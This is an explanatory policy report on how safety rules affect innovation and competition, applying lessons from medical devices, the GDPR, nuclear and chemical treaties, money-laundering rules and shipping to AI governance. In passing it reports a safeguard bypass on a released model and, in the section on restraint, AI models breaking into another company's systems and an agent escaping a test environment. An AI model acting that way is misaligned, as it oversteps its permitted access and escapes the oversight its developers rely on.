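Testing can make a new product easier to sell. A hospital may avoid an unfamiliar device because it can't tell whether it is good, and credible test results reduce that doubt. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, where testing requirements were lighter. They found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the stricter American tests, although the tests also delayed devices and made them more expensive to introduce.

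The balance between these effects probably changes as a product matures. Rogers found that more companies entered the market after the FDA relaxed its rules for established devices, so in those cases the burden of review outweighed any trust it created. Buyers already knew a lot about contact lenses, for example, but they know much less about an AI agent that can move money between accounts. A bank might buy one sooner if an independent body had tested it.

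Rules can also encourage invention by protecting the people who do it. Aghion and colleagues cite a finding by Acharya and colleagues that American states with stronger protection against dismissal had more innovation. One explanation is that employees put more effort into risky projects when their employer can't easily dismiss them after learning what they know. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* mentions twentieth-century British drug regulation as another positive example, but warns that innovation often responds to new rules slowly and indirectly, which makes cause and effect hard to establish.

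Predictable timing seems to matter a great deal. *Risk-appropriate regulations for gene-editing technologies* describes research on genetically modified crops by Smyth and colleagues, who concluded that companies suspended further investment when decisions took longer than six years. Regulators that decided consistently and on time did not have this effect. For new foods, companies still had an average return of about 21% when reviews took 12 to 18 months, within their usual target of 15% to 25%. Companies can plan much more easily for a review of known length than for one that might take two or eight years.

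Unclear rules can even reduce safety by driving developers away from the regulator. The head of one start-up interviewed for *Stuck in translation*, a study of digital health, still didn't know which class of medical device to choose. Other start-ups had recommended "avoiding regulatory-heavy pathways as much as possible". Some interviewees thought careful drug companies were holding back for similar reasons, leaving the field to less experienced firms.

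### Evidence on AI rules

AI rules are too new for studies like these. The AI Act's main high-risk duties don't begin until December 2027, and California's frontier law has been in force for less than a year. Researchers can't measure the effects of a duty until companies have to comply with it. Before then, they can only ask companies what they expect or watch how they prepare, as with the German start-ups whose funding had not changed in response to the AI Act.

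Better evidence on whether rules slow innovation can take years to appear, as Europe's medical device rules show. The EU adopted its current regulation in 2017, but until recently the claim that delays under it reduced innovation rested largely on companies' own reports, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*. Companies know their own plans, but they also benefit if lawmakers believe that rules are expensive. Two studies in 2026 tried to improve on this evidence, one with another survey and the other with an economic model.

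The model helps explain how delay discourages research. A patent's term starts when the inventor files for it, so every month of assessment leaves one month less to sell the device without competition. The model predicts that three extra years of protection for the riskiest devices would increase development for the EU market by about 13%. Governments could therefore keep a slow review and compensate companies with longer protection. This would work less well for AI models, which may be outdated long before a patent expires.

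### The June 2026 withdrawal

A government order in June 2026 showed how much harm a safety measure can do when officials have no less restrictive one ready. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it to defend computer systems.

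Researchers at Amazon then found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. On the evening of 12 June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (CADE Project, 2026) notes that the order did not require a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

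The controls lasted 18 days. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public could use Fable 5 again from 1 July. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

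How much danger the order prevented is disputed. Anthropic says the Amazon technique revealed only routine software flaws, and that several weaker models, including some from its competitors, could find the same ones. If so, attackers lost almost nothing when Fable was suspended. But this is the account of the company whose product was suspended, and the government has not published its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It also says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

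The slowdown from safety rules is easier to describe than to measure. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its older models and its competitors' products stayed available, so most customers could switch to something slightly worse. For them, the order meant a delay of less than three weeks. The fix also has a lasting drawback, because Anthropic's new filter stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

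That filter is evidence that a narrower measure was possible. The government could have given Anthropic a few days to fix the problem, or told it to block security-related requests in the meantime. If those were 2% of all requests, the other 98% could have continued. Officials took a milder approach with OpenAI, asking it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, DW reported. But that was a request, with no published procedure behind it.

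Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames a lack of trusted processes for judging such claims and a lack of remedies that match the danger. Rasser proposes an agency with its own emergency powers, protection against capture by industry, and a way for allies to recognise one another's decisions. The need for protection against capture was obvious in June, when even a sound decision would have looked suspicious because the warning came from Amazon, which also sells AI, and the government was already in a public dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models.

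An international authority would need a similar range of measures: setting a deadline for repairs, blocking one kind of request, restricting access to vetted users and, finally, suspension. It should be able to start with suspension when the evidence is strong, since trying milder steps first could waste time in an emergency. An emergency order could lapse after a week or two unless the authority gave the developer its evidence and an independent panel agreed to extend it. The June order had no such limit, and users abroad had no say in when it would end.

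### Applying this evidence to AI

The finding most applicable to AI is that rules should become lighter as evidence of safety accumulates. The FDA starts with strict controls on unfamiliar medical devices and relaxes them for types with a good record. Spam filters, which have been in use for decades, would easily qualify for lighter rules, but frontier models would not, because a good record for one model is weak evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

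A slow licensing system may cost AI companies more than the figures for medical devices suggest. A contact lens is still good if it reaches the market seven months late, but a frontier model delayed that long might come out after competitors had released something better, and its developer could lose most of the expected revenue.

Liability is a weaker substitute for safety rules in AI than in medical devices. A court can order a manufacturer to compensate a few hundred injured patients, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions. Even the largest AI developer would be like the small device makers in Rogers's study, whose safety improved less because they could not have paid for the harm they caused.

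These studies also measure lost innovation much better than prevented disasters. Rogers could detect changes in injuries because the FDA receives reports of them every year. Rogers estimates from the extra patents that moving one type of device to a lower class is worth about $53 million a year. An AI rule that cost society the same amount in lost inventions would still be worth having if it removed a 1-in-1,900 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. But researchers would be unlikely to observe such a rare disaster, so they would record only the lost inventions.

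## Whether safety rules protect the largest firms from competition

Safety rules can also slow innovation by leaving fewer companies in the market. This can happen because compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear, or because large companies persuade officials to write rules that suit them. Lowering compliance costs would help small companies but do little to stop large ones from influencing the rules.

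### Why fixed costs favour large companies

Two hypothetical companies must each spend €300,000 on compliance for one product. This is within the range Renda and colleagues estimated for the first year of a high-risk system under the AI Act.

| | Small company | Large company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €2 million | €2 billion |
| Compliance cost as a share of revenue | 15% | 0.015% |
| Profit before the cost, at a 10% margin | €200,000 | €200 million |
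| Result after the cost | Loss of €100,000 | Profit of €199.7 million |

A small company can't easily pass the cost of complying with safety rules on to its customers. If compliance costs a large company and a small one €300,000 each, and every customer spends €20,000 a year, the large company can recover the money from its 100,000 customers by charging each of them €3 more. The small company has 100 customers and would have to charge each of them €3,000 more.

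In practice, compliance costs are not entirely fixed, because a large company usually has more products to assess. But even if the large company had 40 high-risk products and paid the full amount for each, it would spend €12 million, or 0.6% of its revenue. The small company would still spend 25 times as large a share of its revenue.

A rule that applies only above a threshold spares most start-ups, but it can still protect market leaders from their closest challengers. An $8 million evaluation would cost 1.3% of revenue for a challenger with $600 million in revenue, but only 0.013% for a leader with $60 billion.

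### Concentration after the GDPR

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Within a week of the GDPR taking effect, the websites had cut their use of these suppliers by 15% for visitors in the EU. They were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the increase came from suppliers that use personal data, and companies owned by Google and Facebook gained relative share.

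The rise in concentration after the GDPR was similar in size to the effect of losing one small supplier out of four. The usual index of concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. For four suppliers with 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, it is 3,000. If the smallest left and the others divided its customers in proportion to their size, the index would rise by 19%, to about 3,580.

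Fixed costs may not be the main explanation, because the websites themselves dropped the suppliers. A website could be held responsible for what its suppliers did with visitors' data, so it had a reason to prefer well-known suppliers. A hospital might likewise choose a large developer's AI model because it expects fewer problems with inspectors. A certificate that small developers could afford would give the hospital a better reason to trust them.

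By the end of 2018, the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, lasting only among advertising suppliers, which regulators were watching most closely. For an AI authority expected to enforce its rules strictly, the advertising result is more relevant than the overall recovery. However, the study measured which suppliers websites chose, so it doesn't show whether customers paid more or got worse service.

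### Lobbying and capture

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) reports on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about the industry's influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, for example by steering attention towards some risks and away from others. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies' control of information. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that overemphasized some goals. This differs from the fear that large companies want strict rules to keep rivals out.

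These interviews are good evidence that companies try to influence policy and of how they do it. They are much weaker evidence of capture, because companies sometimes lobby for good rules and officials sometimes reject what companies ask for. To establish capture, a researcher would have to show that officials changed a rule because of a company's pressure and that the change served the company at the public's expense.

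In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust (competition) law so that they could slow development together. The Trump administration resisted, calling the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Some senators had been more receptive, and earlier in the year had sought a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Even if Congress had passed either exemption, that alone would not have proved regulatory capture, because the exemption might have made AI safer.

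### The dispute over motives

OpenAI says it wants rules that would reduce its own power. Lehane argued in September 2026 that frontier companies now largely set their own safety rules, and that public standards with independent verification would replace this "private governance". He also asked Congress not to entrench incumbents.

OpenAI's earlier blueprint for a federal law would have the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but would not let it approve or block a release. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who thinks a civilian agency working mostly in the open could keep such testing from turning into licensing. Ball sees more danger in classified tests, because a start-up that failed one might never learn why, while a large company with cleared staff and government contracts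 could probably find out.

Critics doubt the companies' motives. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI, and called licensing proposals a terrible idea. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and permission to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats Anthropic's proposal for a collective pause as part of a broader strategy that also includes defence work and cybersecurity.

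The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of power. Lehane means the power to write safety rules, while the critics mean market power. A public standard could take away OpenAI's power to write the rules and still leave the company with fewer competitors.

Motives are hard to prove, and a sincere proposal can harm competition as much as a cynical one, so it is more useful to ask how a rule would affect new rivals. OpenAI supports the California, New York and Illinois laws, whose heaviest duties fall on companies like itself. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that large firms back safety rules to hold back smaller ones. But in its blueprint, OpenAI also asks Congress to override state laws on the same risks. A single national rule would save small developers money, though it could also protect OpenAI from stricter rules later.

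### Open-weight developers

An authority that required every developer to be able to withdraw a model would in effect ban open-weight models, because their developers can't recall the copies people have downloaded.

Closed developers would gain from such a ban. A small clinic that now runs a free model on its own computer, for example, would have to pay a closed developer instead. Lehane says most open models compete on cost, user control and response speed rather than at the frontier, and warns against letting frontier safety rules become "open-weights policy by another name".

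Open models with dangerous abilities still warrant a stricter test before release, even though this benefits companies that sell closed models. An authority could limit the damage to competition by applying the stricter test only to open models shown by testing to exceed a set level of capability. Below that level, open-weight developers would have duties they can perform, such as publishing a warning and a corrected version when someone finds a serious fault. Most of the cheap models that keep prices down would then stay on the market.

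### When competition punishes restraint

Protecting competition can also conflict with safety. In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that now has 1,386 signatories. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of AI development. The AI Daily Brief lists regulatory capture among the criticisms that quickly followed.

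Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a well-known problem in game theory. In this invented example, each cell gives company A's payoff first and company B's second:

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gains one point by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if they both slowed down.

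The real incentives are less one-sided, because companies slowed down by themselves in 2026. OpenAI paused training after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It paused again in September, when an agent escaped from a test environment, and said that this came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

Anthropic then delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Dario Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that it was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

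The delay did much less to slow AI development as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's other research continued. The company therefore risked losing up to six weeks of ground to competitors for an estimated delay in dangerous capabilities of less than a tenth of that time. Any benefit from better security and alignment would be additional.

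Waiting periods might achieve more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, and Amodei wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Lifland: full automation of AI research | Lifland: automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: superintelligence |
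|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days | About 2 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months later, for 60 to 90 days | 126 days later |

Gould and Bostock think the delays are short because researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so their similarity doesn't confirm that the model is right.

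Investors did not seem to punish Anthropic, whose shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, particularly since the shares had fallen the week before. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that restraint can even help a company compete. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. This could spread safety measures that are easy to adopt, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress.

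OpenAI proposed common limits on the same day, 30 November, arguing that without shared rules cautious companies would be left behind. But Constantin reports that it did not say who would check compliance or what the penalty would be for breaking the limits. Without checks and penalties, a company would still gain by promising to slow down and then racing in secret. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" across all the leading companies, instead of case-by-case decisions.

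### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

In most markets, customers lose when competitors agree to improve their products more slowly. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal regardless of their effects, and judge others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

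On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents. Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown on 12 September, and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption, and Lehane confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

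The plaintiffs object only to an agreement between the companies to slow down, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026). They don't claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they accept that each company may slow down by itself. But a slowdown by one company alone is the kind that competition discourages most. Amodei had recognised the legal problem, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

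A safety defence might not succeed in an antitrust case. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. One antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this ruling may stop courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition. Others on the panel think existing law can distinguish genuine safety work from an agreement to restrain competition. Sharing a test for biological weapons risks should be much easier to defend than agreeing not to release a new model before March.

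Almost all the experts opposed an exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Several wanted the Justice Department to issue business review letters, in which it tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. A letter would be quicker than a new law and easier to withdraw, but it would not stop customers from suing. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the competition lawyer Evan Miller also thinks existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

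A public authority could solve much of the problem by setting the limit itself. If a law required every frontier developer to wait 60 days before using a new model for research, each company could comply without an agreement with its rivals. The plaintiffs stress that no agency compelled the 2026 slowdown. An international authority's rule would protect companies in this way only where national law made it binding, because companies that jointly followed a recommendation could still be sued.

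The authority would also have to prevent companies from using its meetings to form a cartel. It could hear from each company separately, keep each company's release plans confidential and leave prices and customers out of its rules. American law generally protects companies that lobby together for a rule, even if they aim to harm a competitor, so antitrust cases would do little to stop companies from capturing the authority.

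### A regulator funded by the industry

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokers fund FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later a condition of releasing a model in the United States. The White House was considering a similar plan, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

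If developers had to pass the tests, not just take them, this body would be a licensing authority. The 30-day wait would also matter more to a new company, because a start-up with a year's worth of cash would spend a twelfth of it waiting.

The plan's most obvious weakness is its funding. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the plan to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can develop their own interests in the industry. The Council's experts propose paying for writing safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry, and using the companies' money for shared testing equipment.

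The way companies split the body's costs also affects competition. If the body cost $200 million a year and charged ten members equally, each would pay $20 million, which is 40% of the revenue of a start-up earning $50 million. If the members' combined revenue were $200 billion and each paid in proportion to its revenue, the start-up would pay $50,000. A company with 40% of the combined revenue would provide 40% of the budget and might expect favours in return. The government could reduce that company's influence by setting the levy in law and collecting it as a tax, so that no company could threaten to withhold its share.

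Independent funding is of little use if the body can't access the models. Companies now grant evaluators access at their own discretion, usually under confidentiality agreements, so a critical evaluator may not be invited back. A legal right of access would remove that threat. The body would hold secrets from every frontier company, and the Council expects spies to target it.

An international authority could not simply adopt the American body's tests. The Council expects governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept standards from an organisation that American companies fund. If they did, any regulatory capture in Washington would spread to their own markets.

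### Other safeguards for competition

Exempting small developers from audits and paperwork is the most direct way to relieve them of fixed costs, as long as they still take the free screening test. The exemption doesn't help a challenger slightly too large to qualify, but charging fees in proportion to revenue would.

Limits on moving between the authority and industry are harder to design, because most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. If former inspectors could not work for any AI developer for five years, few experts would apply. The authority could instead bar new staff from assessing their former employer's models for two years, and require departing staff to wait a year, with pay, before joining a company they had recently inspected. These limits would remove the clearest conflicts of interest but have less effect on an inspector who hopes to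 join a company in three years, so the authority should also have several people sign each decision and publish its reasons.

A competition regulator could review major safety rules before they take effect. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes a checklist for identifying proposed laws that would limit the number of suppliers or their ability to compete. For an AI rule, the regulator could estimate how many developers could afford to comply, check whether existing models would be exempt from duties imposed on new ones, and look for a less restrictive rule that was equally safe. Its opinion should be advisory, because competition officials aren't qualified to judge the risk of a biological attack. In an emergency, the rule could take effect before the review.

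The reviewer should start collecting data on new companies, market shares and prices before the rule takes effect, and use the data to review the rule again after two years. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg could measure the GDPR's effect on websites' suppliers because they had data from before it took effect in May 2018.

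## What existing international regulators show about exemptions and speed of change

An exemption that looks generous in a treaty can still fail the people it is meant to protect, and a sensible limit can soon become outdated. Diplomats have faced both problems for decades in agreements on nuclear material, chemicals, ships, aircraft and trade.

### Small amounts of nuclear material

The IAEA checks that states without nuclear weapons don't turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The basic rules are in the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for its agreements with individual governments. Inspectors must avoid hampering a country's economic and technological development, and must keep routine inspections to the minimum that works. If a government asks, the IAEA must also exempt small amounts of material:

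| Material | Most that a country can have exempted at one time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | 1 kg in total, after an adjustment for enrichment |
| Natural uranium, and depleted uranium with an enrichment above 0.5% | 10 tonnes |
| Depleted uranium with an enrichment of 0.5% or less | 20 tonnes |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The adjustment makes the allowance depend on danger as well as weight. Enrichment (*e*) is the share of the uranium that can easily sustain a chain reaction. At an enrichment of 20% or more, each kilogram counts as *e* kilograms towards the limit, and below 20% it counts as 5*e*². A country could use up its allowance with 5 kg of uranium enriched to 20%, or with 125 kg enriched to 4%, a typical level for power-station fuel.

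The limits apply to the whole country, so nobody can escape inspection by dividing a large stock into small ones. A compute threshold needs a similar safeguard. If a treaty exempted each small data centre separately, a developer could spread a large training run across ten of them. A limit on each company's total exempt computing power would prevent this.

### The small quantities protocol

Many countries have almost no nuclear material, so full safeguards would mean a lot of paperwork for little benefit. In 1971 the IAEA developed a small quantities protocol for them. It suspended most of the detailed procedures as long as a country kept its nuclear material within set limits and had none in a nuclear facility. The IAEA reports that its Board of Governors had approved these protocols for 90 states by June 2005.

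The protocol left the IAEA unable to check whether a country still qualified. Governments could hold small amounts of material without reporting them, and the protocol suspended the agency's right to inspect, as the IAEA explained when it changed the rules. The problem became more obvious in June 2005, when Saudi Arabia signed a protocol while the Board was discussing the protocols' flaws. The Arms Control Association reported that the IAEA was then investigating Saudi Arabia as a possible customer of the secret network through which the Pakistani official Abdul Qadeer Khan sold nuclear technology.

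On 20 September 2005 the Board decided to keep the protocols but tighten their terms, rather than stop offering them and ask countries to give up the ones they had. The IAEA's *The Standard Text of Safeguards Agreements* (2006) sets out the new terms. A country that has a nuclear facility, or plans one, no longer qualifies. Countries that do qualify must send an initial report on their nuclear material, tell the IAEA as soon as they decide to build a facility, and allow inspections. They are still exempt from most of the detailed procedures, and can combine some of their reports into one a year.

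The new terms applied automatically only to new protocols. Each government with an old protocol had to agree to change it, and Saudi Arabia kept its original protocol until the end of 2024. An AI treaty could avoid this delay by making every exemption subject to the current rules, even if the country joined under earlier ones.

Most countries have no frontier developer and no data centre large enough to train a frontier model. An authority could ask them to file a one-page report each year and allow occasional visits. Full duties would begin when a government approved a large data centre, well before anyone could train a model there.

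### The chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has to control nerve agents without burdening factories that make plastics or pesticides. It does this with three lists, called schedules, and with quantities below which a site has no duties. The figures in this table are from the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces it:

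| Schedule | Type of chemical | Declaration required | Routine inspection possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapons agents with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin | From 100 g a year at a research or medical laboratory | From 100 g a year |
| 2 | Dangerous chemicals that industry does not make in large quantities | Above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical | Above 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
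| 3 | Dangerous chemicals that industry may make in large quantities, such as phosgene | Above 30 tonnes a year | Above 200 tonnes |

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, most mixtures that contain only a little of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical need no declaration. A factory that makes 50 tonnes of phosgene a year has to declare it but will not have a routine inspection. AI laws could phase in their duties in the same way.

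The treaty also limits inspectors to 24 hours at a Schedule 3 site, unless the government agrees to an extension, and requires them to give five days' notice. Each year, a country can receive three inspections plus 5% of the number of sites it has declared, up to 20 in total, at these sites and at plants making unlisted chemicals. A country with 100 declared sites would have at most eight inspections. These limits don't apply to a challenge inspection, which one member can request when it suspects another of cheating.

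The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, even if the chemical is exempt from routine checks or missing from the treaty's schedules. The general ban matters because any list will have gaps. In August 2020, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on the schedules, although governments had added similar substances only two months earlier. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) uses such cases to argue that governments should reaffirm the general ban. An AI treaty would need a similar ban, so that a developer who knowingly helped someone build a biological weapon could not use the fact that its model was below the compute threshold as a defense.

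### When strict rules reached shellfish testing

The convention explicitly requires governments and inspectors to apply it in a way that avoids hampering economic or technological development. Inspectors must also use the least intrusive methods that let them do their job efficiently and on time. An early dispute over saxitoxin showed that this duty may achieve little by itself.

Saxitoxin, a natural poison that accumulates in shellfish and can kill people who eat them, is on Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Food inspectors need tiny samples of it to calibrate their tests, and the treaty required the sending and receiving governments to notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any sample crossed a border. According to the OPCW's *Technical Seminar on Saxitoxin* (1998), deliveries that used to arrive within days could take six or eight weeks under this rule, while nobody could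 predict when the algae that produce the poison would next bloom. More than 30 countries had monitoring programmes that might need the samples.

One supplier sent the poison in units of 360 micrograms, far less than a lethal dose. The OPCW invited ten scientists to the seminar, and 37 government experts and other scientists from 22 countries also took part. Thirteen of the scientists signed a statement warning that the 30-day notice put lives at risk. Supplies of a radioactive form used in research had stopped for every country that could not purify its own, which completely halted some work on antidotes.

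Governments then agreed that transfers of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes needed notice only by the time of the transfer. The change took effect on 31 October 1999, according to the OPCW's *Amendments to National Implementing Legislation* (2000). That was 13 months after the seminar and two and a half years after the treaty came into force. The scientists' statement had asked for the same relief for urgent research, but the change did not include it.

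The convention's drafters put saxitoxin in the strictest tier because of what it could do, and did not allow for how little of it a food laboratory uses. An AI authority could make the same mistake with a model that helps to design vaccines. A general duty to avoid hampering innovation would help the model's developer only if the developer could request relief and get an answer within weeks.

### Why banks drop low-risk customers

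Even a well-designed exemption can fail if the people who are meant to apply it are afraid to. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the global standards against money laundering, wants banks to match their checks to each customer's risk, with simple checks for low-risk customers. Many banks have instead closed such customers' accounts, a practice known as de-risking.

Banks have an incentive to close accounts that are almost certainly harmless. Suppose a customer brings in $200 a year and a simple check costs $20. The bank thinks there is a 1-in-100,000 chance each year that the customer will turn out to be laundering money and that regulators will fine the bank $50 million. The expected fine is $500 a year, so the bank loses money by keeping the account and pays nothing for the trouble that closing it causes.

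In 2013, Barclays told many British money-transfer companies that it would close their accounts. One was Dahabshiil, which carried much of the money Somalis abroad sent to their families. A few months earlier, HSBC had agreed to pay American authorities $1.9 billion over failures including weak money-laundering controls. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the number of correspondent banks, which handle payments for banks in other countries, fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018. Both money-laundering rules and low profits contributed to that decline.

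FATF stated in 2014 that its standards did not call for dropping whole groups of customers, but it changed the standards more than ten years later. On 25 February 2025, FATF (2025) announced amendments that put more weight on proportionality and simplified checks, and noted that about 1.4 billion people still had no bank account. The amendments replaced "commensurate" with "proportionate", according to Comsure's *FATF's 2025 implementation of revisions to the FATF Standards* (2025). The Paypers' *FATF updates guidance on financial inclusion and AML measures* (2025) reported that new guidance followed in June.

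The amendments should make it easier for a bank to defend simple checks to its regulator. But the bank can still be punished if a customer it treated as low-risk turns out to be a criminal, and that risk is its main reason for closing accounts.

Cloud companies could do the same under an AI treaty. Several proposals would make them check who their customers are and report large training runs. A cloud company that faced a huge fine for serving one dangerous developer might refuse every small laboratory it didn't know, even if the treaty exempted small training runs. To prevent this, the authority could promise not to penalise a company that honestly carried out the simple check. It could also require cloud companies to give reasons for each refusal and publish how many customers they refuse. The promise would sometimes protect a careless company, so it should not cover one that ignored obvious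 warning signs.

### A legal ceiling on burdens

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules set a more precise limit than a duty to avoid hampering development. Under Article 2.2 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country's product rules must not be "more trade-restrictive than necessary" to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. If another government complains, a panel considers how far the rule achieves its aim, how much it restricts trade and how serious the consequences of not achieving the aim would be. The complaining government usually has to suggest an alternative, and it wins if that alternative is reasonably available, would restrict trade less and would achieve the aim to the same degree.

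An AI treaty could extend this test from trade to innovation. For example, a government could challenge a 90-day wait before release by showing that more testers would find as many faults in 30 days. The authority would then have to shorten the wait or explain why the alternative was worse.

A necessity test removes needless burdens, but it does not require the last bit of safety to be worth the burden it adds. In the hypothetical frontier-model example, self-testing gave a larger net benefit than an outside evaluation, but the evaluation would probably survive a WTO-style challenge because self-testing prevented less of the harm. To ensure full proportionality, a treaty would have to separately require a comparison of the added safety with the added burden.

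WTO cases are also too slow for AI. Honduras complained in April 2012 about Australia's law requiring plain packaging for tobacco, and lost its final appeal in June 2020. Only governments can bring such cases, so a start-up would have to persuade its government to bring one. A useful ceiling on AI rules would need to let developers bring cases directly and require decisions within weeks.

### Silence as consent in shipping

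Central bodies are often slow to change their rules, as critics of a central AI authority point out, but some treaties have found ways around this. Shipping governments had good reason to look for one. Changes to their 1960 safety convention needed explicit acceptance by two-thirds of its members, and none of the changes that they adopted between 1966 and 1973 ever took effect. Their 1974 convention, known as SOLAS, introduced tacit acceptance for most technical rules:

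1. A government proposes a change, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) circulates it at least six months before the vote.
2. The member governments adopt it by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
3. They have two years to object, or a shorter period of at least one year if they choose. The change fails if more than a third of them object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
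4. Otherwise, it takes effect six months later for everyone except the governments that objected.

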